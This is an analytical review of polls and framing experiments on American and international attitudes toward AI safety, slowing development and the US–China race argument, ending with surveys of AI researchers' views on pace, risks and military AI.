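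√(3.5² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.5 points

The 13-point gap is probably not due to chance. AP-NORC let people call the pace "about right", and 27% did. Some of them may think companies have not gone too fast so far but still want them to slow down as models get more powerful. Quinnipiac's option to stop also included a sensible reason for stopping and a point at which work could resume, which makes it easier to choose than a plain halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers another September poll, likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

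In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing, 13% called it bad, and 32% were unsure or did not answer. The 55% is low mostly because so many people gave no opinion. Among those who took a side, 81% (55/68) were in favour, close to Quinnipiac's 77%.

In a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, half said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put the figure at 71% (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share of Americans who want AI to slow down or think it is moving too fast ranges from 50% to 77%, depending on the question. Support for going faster is low wherever pollsters measured it, with 8% telling AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly.

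Gold's article also reports that the voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, which is a reason for caution about all of these figures. People who have given a subject little thought can still answer a question about it, but they may drop that answer once someone argues with them.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, according to the Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the question didn't make them choose between goals. But they rated all the goals on the same scale, so the results show how competing with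 China compares with other goals, which a single question about leadership can't show. Its place below innovation suggests that Americans don't think of AI mainly as a contest with China.

That result seems to conflict with Quinnipiac's poll, in which 69% said staying ahead of China was important. The 69% may include people who called it only somewhat important, whereas AP-NORC's figure leaves out such answers. The questions also differ, since a person can be glad to stay ahead without wanting the government to make competing a priority. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not understand why China's work on AI should stop Americans from being "more humane about it".

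People's fears about AI may also affect how they see China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone in the first group who fears misuse by the Chinese government could support safety standards and also want the United States to stay ahead. Someone who mainly fears runaway AI has less reason to care which country builds it. The race argument should therefore appeal much more to the first group, but pollsters who ask only whether people are worried about AI can't tell the two groups apart.

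### Party and age

Majorities of both main parties choose safety in most trade-off polls, but the gap between the parties varies a lot. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% of voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) gives party figures from a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October. The table compares these polls with others, in per cent.

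| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| Put the public interest before innovation (Balara, May 2026) | 83 | 82 | 77 |
| Coordinate with other countries (Balara, May 2026) | About 60 | 50 | About 40 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76 | – | 54 |
| Support stricter regulation (商傳媒, October 2026) | 80 | – | 61 |
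| AI brings a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, October 2026) | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Republicans and Democrats are less than 10 points apart on the two questions that set safety or the public interest against speed or innovation. They are about 20 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast and on whether the government should regulate it more strictly, and neither of those questions mentions a tradeoff. If Republicans mainly objected to giving up speed or innovation for safety, one would expect the larger gap on the first two questions.

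One explanation is that people answering the second pair of questions were judging how things are going under a Republican president. Gallup asked about keeping rules, which a Republican can support without criticising anyone. Another possible explanation is timing. Gallup and Fox News ran their polls before September 2026, while the polls with the larger gaps on pace and regulation came after Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown on the grounds that China would benefit. Voters often follow their party's leaders on subjects they know little about. One poll per question is not enough to separate the effects of wording and timing. Even so, 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and in the October poll a third of Republicans thought the Trump administration was not taking its risks seriously enough.

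The older polls give some support to the timing explanation. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, published before the 2024 election, describes polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats wanted policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. Republicans were, if anything, slightly more cautious. The article also reports that 82% of Americans supported slower development and 83% feared that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The institute wants stricter rules and uses volunteer samples, which makes the percentages doubtful, but those problems would not obviously affect one party more than the other.

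Change Research's two surveys also suggest that support for regulation depends on what people are told it might sacrifice. In March 2025, a majority in every party preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, when the trade-off was potentially losing the lead to China, Swartz says only that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. That wording suggests that Republican support had fallen below half. However, the surveys were a year apart, and American politics around AI changed a good deal in that time.

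When AP-NORC asked about priorities, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Republicans were more likely to call economic growth and competing with countries such as China highly important, and Democrats were more likely to say so about limiting environmental harm. This suggests that the parties share the main safety concern but disagree about how important it is to compete with China, which fits Politico's finding about Trump voters.

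Age differences are less consistent. Voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want careful development in the December Fox News poll, and adults under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those 60 and older in AP-NORC's. Yet in May, 69% of voters under 30 thought AI regulation was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over, and 66% of the younger group put the public interest before innovation, compared with 88% of the older. This may be because younger voters want AI to slow down but don't expect the government to do it well. When Fox News asked in December who should oversee AI, older voters preferred Congress, while younger voters thought the tech industry should monitor its own AI.

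### Who paid for the polls

News organisations commissioned or co-sponsored many of the polls: Axios, Fox News, Politico, Reuters, the Associated Press, and ABC News with the Washington Post. Fox News hires a Democratic firm and a Republican firm to run its surveys together, which makes questions that favour one party less likely. Quinnipiac University ran its poll with its own schools of computing and business. Change Research names no client and offers its full results to people who sign up for its data portal. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which has an interest in American technological leadership.

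The survey in Gold's article was made for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, who lost a congressional race in New York in which the AI industry had made him one of its main targets. The organisation would presumably welcome evidence that people think AI is developing too fast, but the poll's figure of 50% is lower than those of AP-NORC and Economist/YouGov. The sponsor's interest is clearer in the finding that the American public should decide the future of AI, "not billionaires in Silicon Valley". Few voters of either party would side with the billionaires, so agreement on that point is weak evidence of which policies they want.

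Across all the polls, what respondents are told they would have to give up predicts the result better than the sponsor's position does. Fox News and Quinnipiac have no obvious shared agenda, yet both found majorities for caution about as large as the AI Policy Institute's.

### Working with other countries

Coordination could, in principle, remove the trade-off between speed and safety, because the United States could slow down without falling behind if other countries accepted the same limits. The two main polls on coordination have conflicting results.

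In Gallup's 2025 survey, 61% wanted the United States to develop AI with a larger or smaller group of allies, and 14% wanted it to work alone. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51% of voters wanted to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently, a tie within the margin of error. The contrast between the polls is sharper without the roughly one quarter of Gallup's respondents who chose none of the three options, since 81% of the rest (61/75) preferred some form of partnership.

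Gallup asked with whom the country should develop AI and offered only friendly partners. Fox News asked about coordination with "other countries", which could include China, in the context of regulation. Many people who favour an allied AI programme would object to letting a rival government influence American rules. Gallup also offered two kinds of partnership and only one way of going alone, which may have led people with no firm view to choose partnership as a middle option. Neither question was about an agreement with China, the form of coordination that would matter most for slowing a race.

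Age made little difference in the Fox News poll. Voters 65 and over preferred coordination by 54% to 45%, and those under 30 were divided, 49% to 50%. Party mattered far more. About 6 in 10 Democrats preferred coordination, 6 in 10 Republicans preferred acting independently, and independents were evenly divided.

Seventy-seven percent of Republicans in that poll also put the public interest before innovation, so at least 37% of them (77 + 60 − 100) wanted protective rules at home and no coordination abroad. If the race argument is right, this approach to safety would set the United States back the most, because the rules would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. These voters may not believe the argument, or may think the United States is far enough ahead to keep its lead under the rules. They may also distrust international agreements so much that they would rather accept the disadvantage.

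## Experiments that change the wording or the argument

Trade-off polls differ in more than their wording, so measuring the effect of an argument about China requires a framing experiment, which randomly assigns participants to read different texts. Few researchers have run one, and the most complete dates from 2018.

### The 2018 arms-race experiment

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 6 to 14 June 2018. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Each of the other three groups, of about 500 people, read a different continuation.

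The nationalist text described a call by some military and technology leaders for much more government investment to keep American AI ahead of China's. It included a passage from a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.

Respondents given the war-risk text read that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand or control, and that this could lead to catastrophic accidents, such as a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. The text ended with Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of World War Three".

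The common-humanity text had the same paragraph about accidents but ended with a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation. He added that, with proper management, researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

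The table gives the percentages who agreed and disagreed. The average scores, calculated from the answers in the appendix, leave out the 12% to 16% who gave no opinion.

| Text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: average | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49 | 14 | 0.62 | 49 | 16 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48 | 17 | 0.54 | 46 | 19 | 0.44 |
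| War risk | 46 | 20 | 0.43 | 50 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 0.61 | 51 | 15 | 0.60 |

The nationalist text, which is closest to what politicians now say about China, did not increase support for military AI. Support was slightly lower than in the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the war-risk text had an effect that Zhang and Dafoe could distinguish from chance, and it lowered support for military investment. No text clearly changed support for cooperation.

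### What "27%" means

The war-risk text lowered the share of people who agreed with military investment by only about three percentage points, from 49% to 46%. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, reports that the text decreased agreement "by 27%", so this figure can't mean 27 percentage points.

It could mean 0.27 points on the answer scale, but the published answers don't fit that either. The average score is

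average = (2 × strongly agree + agree − disagree − 2 × strongly disagree) / share with an opinion

The score is 0.62 (54.0 / 86.7) for the control group and 0.43 (37.7 / 87.6) for the war-risk group, which is 0.19 points, or 31%, lower.

The 27% is therefore most likely a relative decline, and one way of calculating it gives that number. Among people with an opinion, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 41 percentage points in the control group and by 30 in the war-risk group, a fall of 27%. The match may be a coincidence, but either way "27%" makes a small change sound large, because most people who read about a possible third world war answered much as they would have otherwise.

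The effect is also less certain than it looks. Ignoring the survey weights, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.08 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.35. In a single test, chance would produce a difference this large about 1.5% of the time. But the experiment had three texts and two statements, and so six comparisons with the control group. Even if no text had any effect, at least one comparison would look this strong about 9% of the time (1 − 0.985⁶, treating the tests as independent). Elsewhere in their report, Zhang and Dafoe use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests the threshold would be 0.8%, and the war-risk effect would not be significant.

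The result for the common-humanity text is another reason for doubt. Its readers saw the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, yet their support for military investment was almost identical to the control group's. Musk's mention of a world war may have alarmed people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them. The war-risk result may also have been partly due to chance.

### A control group that also read about a race

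All four groups read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding an argument to the race framing. Measuring the effect of the framing itself would require some respondents to read about Chinese and American AI without any mention of a race.

The statements also contained much of what the texts were meant to add, so even the control group read that investment would stop the United States from falling behind China and that it might worsen the arms race. The nationalist text therefore added little, which may be why it had so little effect.

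Many respondents had probably read the war-risk argument earlier in the survey too. Each respondent rated five AI policy problems drawn at random from a list of 13. One problem on the list was a US–China arms race, and its description contained the war-risk text's warning almost word for word. Of the 2,000 respondents, 766 read that description, apparently before the experiment began. If so, nearly four in ten people in the control group had already read the warning that was supposed to set the war-risk group apart, and the experiment would have understated the warning's effect.

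With about 500 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about nine percentage points or more in the share who agreed. It would usually have missed a shift of four or five points, which could matter in a close political fight.

### Wanting to invest and wanting to cooperate

Zhang and Dafoe found almost no correlation (−0.05) between views on investing in military AI and views on cooperating with China. The two sound like rival policies, and if everyone saw them that way, the correlation would be close to −1. At −0.05, views on investment would explain only 0.25% of the variation in views on cooperation.

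Many people evidently did not see the policies as alternatives. Respondents gave an average probability of 48% that the two countries could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values. Someone who thinks cooperation has about an even chance of failing might reasonably want it and also want military AI in case it fails.

A correlation near zero can also arise when two groups of respondents offset each other. Some may have seen a strict choice between the policies, while others may have agreed with both statements because they tend to agree with any statement. The public may therefore see more of a conflict than the correlation of −0.05 suggests.

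The chapter also reports that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured military investment. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation. If the two views were almost unrelated, that share should be close to the share of all respondents who favoured investment, which was about 48%. The 29% looks more like the share of everyone with an opinion who agreed with *both* statements. About 55% of that group favoured investment and 57% favoured cooperation, so about 31% would favour both if the views were unrelated.

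Zhang and Dafoe conclude that people who read the war-risk text were more likely to see the policies as mutually exclusive. The correlation in that group was −0.12, against −0.06 in the control group, but with groups this small, chance often produces a gap of 0.06. The policy scores support their view better. The war-risk group scored cooperation clearly above investment (0.61 to 0.43), while the other groups scored the two about equally.

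### Asking the same people twice

America's New Majority Project, which sorts voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority" in its polling, found a much larger shift. It asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it. It then had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again.

| Preference | Before | After | Change in points |
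|---|---|---|---|
| Limit AI development | 66 | 50 | −16 |
| Allow rapid development | 19 | 33 | +14 |
| Neither | 15 | 17 | +2 |

The share who preferred rapid development rose by nearly three quarters, but the share who preferred limits was still 17 points higher. This suggests that hearing the China argument can change some people's minds within minutes but isn't enough by itself to create a majority for rapid development.

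The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain the shift. But there was no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so something other than the argument could explain it. When a pollster raises a threat and then repeats a question, respondents can guess that the threat is supposed to matter, and some will change their answers to fit. Others will stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of the argument's effect. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 16 points.

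The project's summary also reports two other questions on China. In one, 43% agreed that a Chinese lead would be a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home, and in the other, 74% said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. If these came between the two versions of the main question, respondents had thought about China leading and about China breaking an agreement before they answered again, but had not been reminded that hurrying might endanger Americans too.

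A randomised version would be easy to run. Each person would answer once, with a random half of the sample reading the argument first. If the true effect were 16 points, a pollster would need only about 150 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Eight ways to ask about oversight

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters eight differently worded questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. Five questions were forced choices, and the other three asked whether people supported or opposed a proposal after reading an argument on each side. The table shortens the wording.

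| Oversight option | Alternative or objection | All voters: for and against | For: under 35 | For: 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 to 8 | 75 | 84 |
| Law requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71 to 13 | 46 | 83 |
| Government focus on safety review | Government focus on quick development | 69 to 19 | 55 | 78 |
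| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68 to 20 | 53 | 79 |
| Required pre-release review | Voluntary review | 65 to 22 | 50 | 74 |
| Formal safety review process | Red tape, slower innovation | 65 to 19 | 44 | 74 |
| Standards set by government | Standards set by companies | 62 to 24 | 49 | 75 |
| Government tests for national security risks | Government influence, slower American AI | 59 to 23 | 51 | 64 |

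The institute attributes the range to framing, but the questions also concern different policies. Someone can want companies to meet safety standards without wanting government experts to test their models. The 19-point range therefore reflects differences in both policy and wording, and we can't separate the two using this poll.

The wordings were apparently not assigned at random, although the AI Policy Institute's methodology section mentions "split-sample experiments", in which different people get different versions. The detailed tables (AI Policy Institute, 2026) list 1,006 or 1,007 respondents, the whole sample, for each of the eight questions. Everyone seems to have answered all eight, six of them in a row, so an early answer could have influenced later ones.

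Oversight beat the alternative in every age group, but among voters under 35 its support was below half on three of the eight questions. The figures for this group come from 215 people and have a margin of error of about nine points, allowing for weighting. Pew also found that volunteer samples were least accurate for young adults.

None of the eight questions named China. The closest asked what the government should focus on, and began with the statement that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors". Sixty-nine percent still preferred a focus on safety review. In the next question, the case against oversight was about red tape and slower innovation, and 68% chose a formal review. Mentioning foreign rivals therefore did not visibly reduce support for oversight, though the question that mentioned them also included the view of some officials that releasing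 models without review posed serious national security risks.

The survey's question on shared safety standards with other countries did mention China, in the opposing argument. Fifty-five percent supported shared standards and 26% opposed them; among Republicans, 49% were in support and 33% opposed. That is less support than any of the eight oversight questions received. The reference to China may be the reason, but the opposing argument also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, and some people dislike international agreements of any kind. The survey had no version of the question without China, so the effect of mentioning it is unknown.

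Concern about foreign rivals can also make restrictions more popular. When the institute asked voters which goal they put first, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public. The usual race argument is that developers need freedom so that America can keep its advantage, but here voters had to choose between the two. The first option combined two aims, however, and few people would oppose keeping powerful AI from enemies.

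### Changing the alternative

The survey's largest shifts came from changing the alternatives people could choose. Support for the data center ban fell from 57% to 38% when the AI Policy Institute changed the alternatives but kept the wording of the ban the same.

Support fell even more for a ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows them to be safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory guardrails. Depending on which comparison they cited, an advocate could truthfully report that nearly two thirds of voters prefer a ban or that only about a fifth do.

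These voters may have held the same preferences throughout. Someone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation, and guardrails when they are an option. Since the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) preferred a ban to no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails.

The race argument often reduces the options to developing AI at full speed or letting China win. A poll with only those two answers would miss everyone who wants to keep building AI under rules. It could make the public look keen to race or keen to stop, depending on which extreme people disliked more.

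### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a conjoint experiment that the survey company Dynata ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features, each with two possible values:

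- its purpose was to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI;
- government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would regulate AI at the national or the international level.

The researchers varied these values at random. A respondent might choose between a national safety rule written by government and an international innovation rule written by firms. The researchers can measure how much each feature matters because the effects of the others average out over many choices.

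Across all seven countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also favoured government over firms and international over national rules, but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

The 12 points understate how often safety won a direct contest. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice said nothing about safety or innovation. If p is the share of people who chose safety when the purposes differed, then

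0.57 × (2p − 1) = 0.12

which gives p ≈ 0.61. Safety beat innovation by about 61% to 39%. By the same reasoning, international rules beat national ones by only about 53% to 47%.

Sixty-one percent is well below the four in five Americans who chose safety in several ordinary polls, but the methods aren't directly comparable. Each proposal also had two other features, so a person who cared most about who wrote the rules might choose a proposal for that reason even if they liked its purpose less. The innovation proposals also still regulated AI, rather than letting development go as fast as possible.

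The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). On average, respondents across the seven countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. The results for these two countries, which are supposedly racing, matter most for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

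People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally also preferred safety more strongly. Those with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job preferred it less strongly. If politicians mostly talk to people in this second group, they may underestimate how much their voters care about safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg did not test the race framing. None of the three features involved China, a rival or a lost lead, and the study presented innovation as a general good. The introduction to the warfare questions mentioned battlefield advantage as a benefit of AI, but all respondents read it, so its effect is unknown. Respondents preferred safety about as strongly for warfare as for the workplace and policing, even though the fear of falling behind should be greatest in warfare.

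Researchers could adapt this design to test the race argument by varying whether China accepts the same limits and whether the United States is expected to keep its lead, see it shrink or lose it. They could then measure how much safety people want in return for a smaller or lost lead.

### News articles and games

Longer texts about AI in general have changed opinions more than Zhang and Dafoe's short ones did. In May 2024, about 3,000 American volunteers read a mock news article of just over 400 words on the benefits of AI, a parallel one of similar length on its risks, or only a short definition. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the one on risks lowered it by 0.67. Reading about risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but reading about benefits did not reduce it.

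The China argument might likewise make people keener on AI without turning them against rules, but this is a guess, because neither article was about international competition. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this check to the control group, which had no article. The remaining readers may therefore have been more attentive than the control group.

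*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) placed participants in a simulated race instead of describing one to them. Pairs repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how many rounds there would be. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and conclude that people's general attitude to risk does not fully explain them.

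This evidence is about how players behave under competition, not what voters want from their government. It does suggest another possible reason why the nationalist text had no visible effect in 2018. Survey respondents lose nothing by ignoring a statement that China may be getting ahead, whereas players who fall behind stand to lose something in the next round.

### How long the effects last

Zhang and Dafoe asked for opinions right after people read the texts, and America's New Majority Project measured the shift in opinion within a single survey. Neither result shows whether people still held those opinions a week later. Opinions that change after a few sentences can change back just as easily, especially on a subject that voters rank low among their concerns. Zhang and Dafoe suggested trying videos or newspaper opinion pieces. Earlier research by Coppock and colleagues had found that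 opinion pieces have long-lasting effects.

Repeating the race argument could persuade people even if hearing it once has little effect. A voter may hear it dozens of times from a president they trust, and an experiment that shows people an anonymous text once can't reproduce that. Repetition also makes new experiments harder to interpret. Gallup found that by 2025 most Americans already thought a global AI competition was under way. If everyone who would be persuaded by the argument already had been, another paragraph about China would have no effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the argument doesn't work.

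There is less evidence on how people respond when they hear both sides. The closest is the AI Policy Institute's question on shared standards, in which voters read both the China objection and the case for coordination. They still supported standards by about two to one. This suggests that the objection doesn't outweigh a competing argument, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds because of the objection.

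No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly varied whether Americans hear that safety rules could let China take the lead. A good one would have four groups: one would read no argument, one the China argument, one the argument that racing makes both countries less safe, and one both arguments. Everyone would answer the same question straight away and again a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each, or nearly 6,300 in all. They would have to recruit more than that because some people would drop out before the second interview.

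## Surveys of AI researchers and national security professionals

No large survey appears to have put that argument to AI researchers either. Survey teams have asked researchers when they expect machines to match humans, how likely a catastrophe is and whom they trust, but apparently not whether their country should keep ahead of China at some cost to safety. One reason may be that the samples are international, and a question about falling behind China means little to someone who works in Beijing or Munich.

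Three surveys of AI researchers come closest to covering this topic. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked authors from two leading machine learning conferences which organisations they trusted with AI (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a larger group of conference authors how fast they wanted AI to progress (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers who had published AI articles what worried them and whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

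| Survey | Date | Respondents | Share of those invited | Nearest question to the race argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 20% | Trust in militaries and Chinese technology companies |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Preferred pace of AI progress worldwide |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible |

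The answers show whether researchers wanted AI to advance quickly and how much they trusted the institutions that would run a national AI effort. How they would weigh a Chinese lead against safety remains unknown.

### The pace researchers wanted in 2023

Grace and colleagues ran their survey for AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned conference authors since 2016. They asked 675 people which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Five percent chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. Overall, 38% wanted faster progress and 35% wanted slower, a gap that could be due to chance.

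The full wording of the question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) told respondents to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". The race argument against slowing down doesn't apply under that assumption, because no company or country would fall behind. Someone who wants everybody to slow down may still oppose a slowdown by the United States alone. It is rare to support a slowdown by one country but oppose a worldwide one, since someone who dislikes a worldwide slowdown has little reason to want one in a single country. So 35% is probably close to the most support these researchers could have given to a slowdown by one country.

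Researchers who were happy with the current speed might still have accepted some delay in return for better testing, so their answers about speed do not set a limit on their support for safety rules. Seventy percent of those who answered another question wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, although that question, like one about leadership, did not ask them to give anything up in return.

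Many of the researchers also shared one of the fears behind the race argument. Of the 1,345 who rated eleven possible developments, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. They could have had any government in mind, and their ratings don't show whether they thought an American lead would help. None of the eleven developments was about a race between countries.

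These answers are now three years old, and "current speed" meant the speed of October 2023. Progress since then may have sped up more than researchers who wanted it somewhat faster would have liked. Opinion in the field can also change quickly. Between the 2022 survey and the one a year later, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

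The results of a newer survey, from 2024, don't seem to be public. When the forum user AlexChalk asked for more recent work in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied that the results "should be out soon", but the AI Impacts blog had listed none by January 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a more up-to-date source, a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters that the institute questions every month. One recent round covered security and geopolitics. But the panelists make forecasts, which don't show whether they want a race.

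Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to how the AI Impacts surveys framed their questions and to their funding links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. These criticisms matter most for the extinction questions. Sponsorship is a poor explanation for the result on pace, because a sponsor who feared AI would have hoped for more than 35% in favour of slower progress.

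### The 3% who worry most about extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI-related articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on a website where researchers share their work, often before peer review. They emailed a random sample of 99,516. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the analysis covers 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. UK Research and Innovation helped pay for the project, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). This public funder has no obvious stake in an AI race.

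To compare researchers with the public, the team used a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. The top three concerns in both groups were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the researchers' figures as 77%, 65% and 59%. Researchers' fourth concern was that people would spend less time with one another, while the public's was worse customer service. The question was about harm to people's lives, so it is a poor test of concern about international competition.

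The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk, meaning the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophic or irreversible harm. Even the most common worry, malicious use, reached only 10.6%, because most people named one thing and the answers covered dozens of worries. A further 4.0% wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0% about humans losing their agency. Together, existential risk and these two categories account for at most 8.4% of respondents, and less if some answers fell into more than one category.

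A researcher's main worry also does not show how likely they think other risks are. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. A researcher who believes that could still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure shows that most researchers have a different main worry, but not that they consider extinction implausible.

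When asked what worried them, only about seven of the researchers (0.2%) named geopolitics. One of them feared "a new cold war-era". The true share is probably higher, since the team classified at least one answer that mentioned armed forces as malicious use. The survey took place before President Trump returned to office, when American officials spoke less about dominance in AI.

Tech Brew reports that four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, 29% agreed, and about three in ten took neither side. The 40% does not measure support for slowing down, because people who were content with the current pace, or even wanted a slightly faster one, could also disagree with "as quickly as possible".

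Those who agreed were more likely to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as humans at most tasks, is inevitable. Fifty-one percent of all respondents thought so. This connection resembles the race argument that if someone will build the technology anyway, it is better to get there first. But the researchers who saw AGI as inevitable also expected more benefits from AI, which would be a reason to hurry even without rivals.

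### Trust, military work and AGI

Respondents wanted governments to spend more on AI for healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. Researchers who feared that China would gain a military lead would have had reason to support military AI more strongly. But three quarters of those who said where they worked were outside the United States, and many of them may not have seen their own countries as competing with China.

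AI researchers already lacked enthusiasm for military AI in 2019. Zhang and colleagues surveyed them that year, before ChatGPT was released, and found high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, such as logistics. Their distrust of Chinese companies is a reason to want an American lead, but they also have a reason to oppose a crash programme to get one, because they distrust militaries.

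Researchers came closest to answering a trade-off question in a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described by O'Donovan and colleagues. Seventy-seven percent prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. However, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Many of them would therefore have seen little sacrifice in pursuing it less directly.

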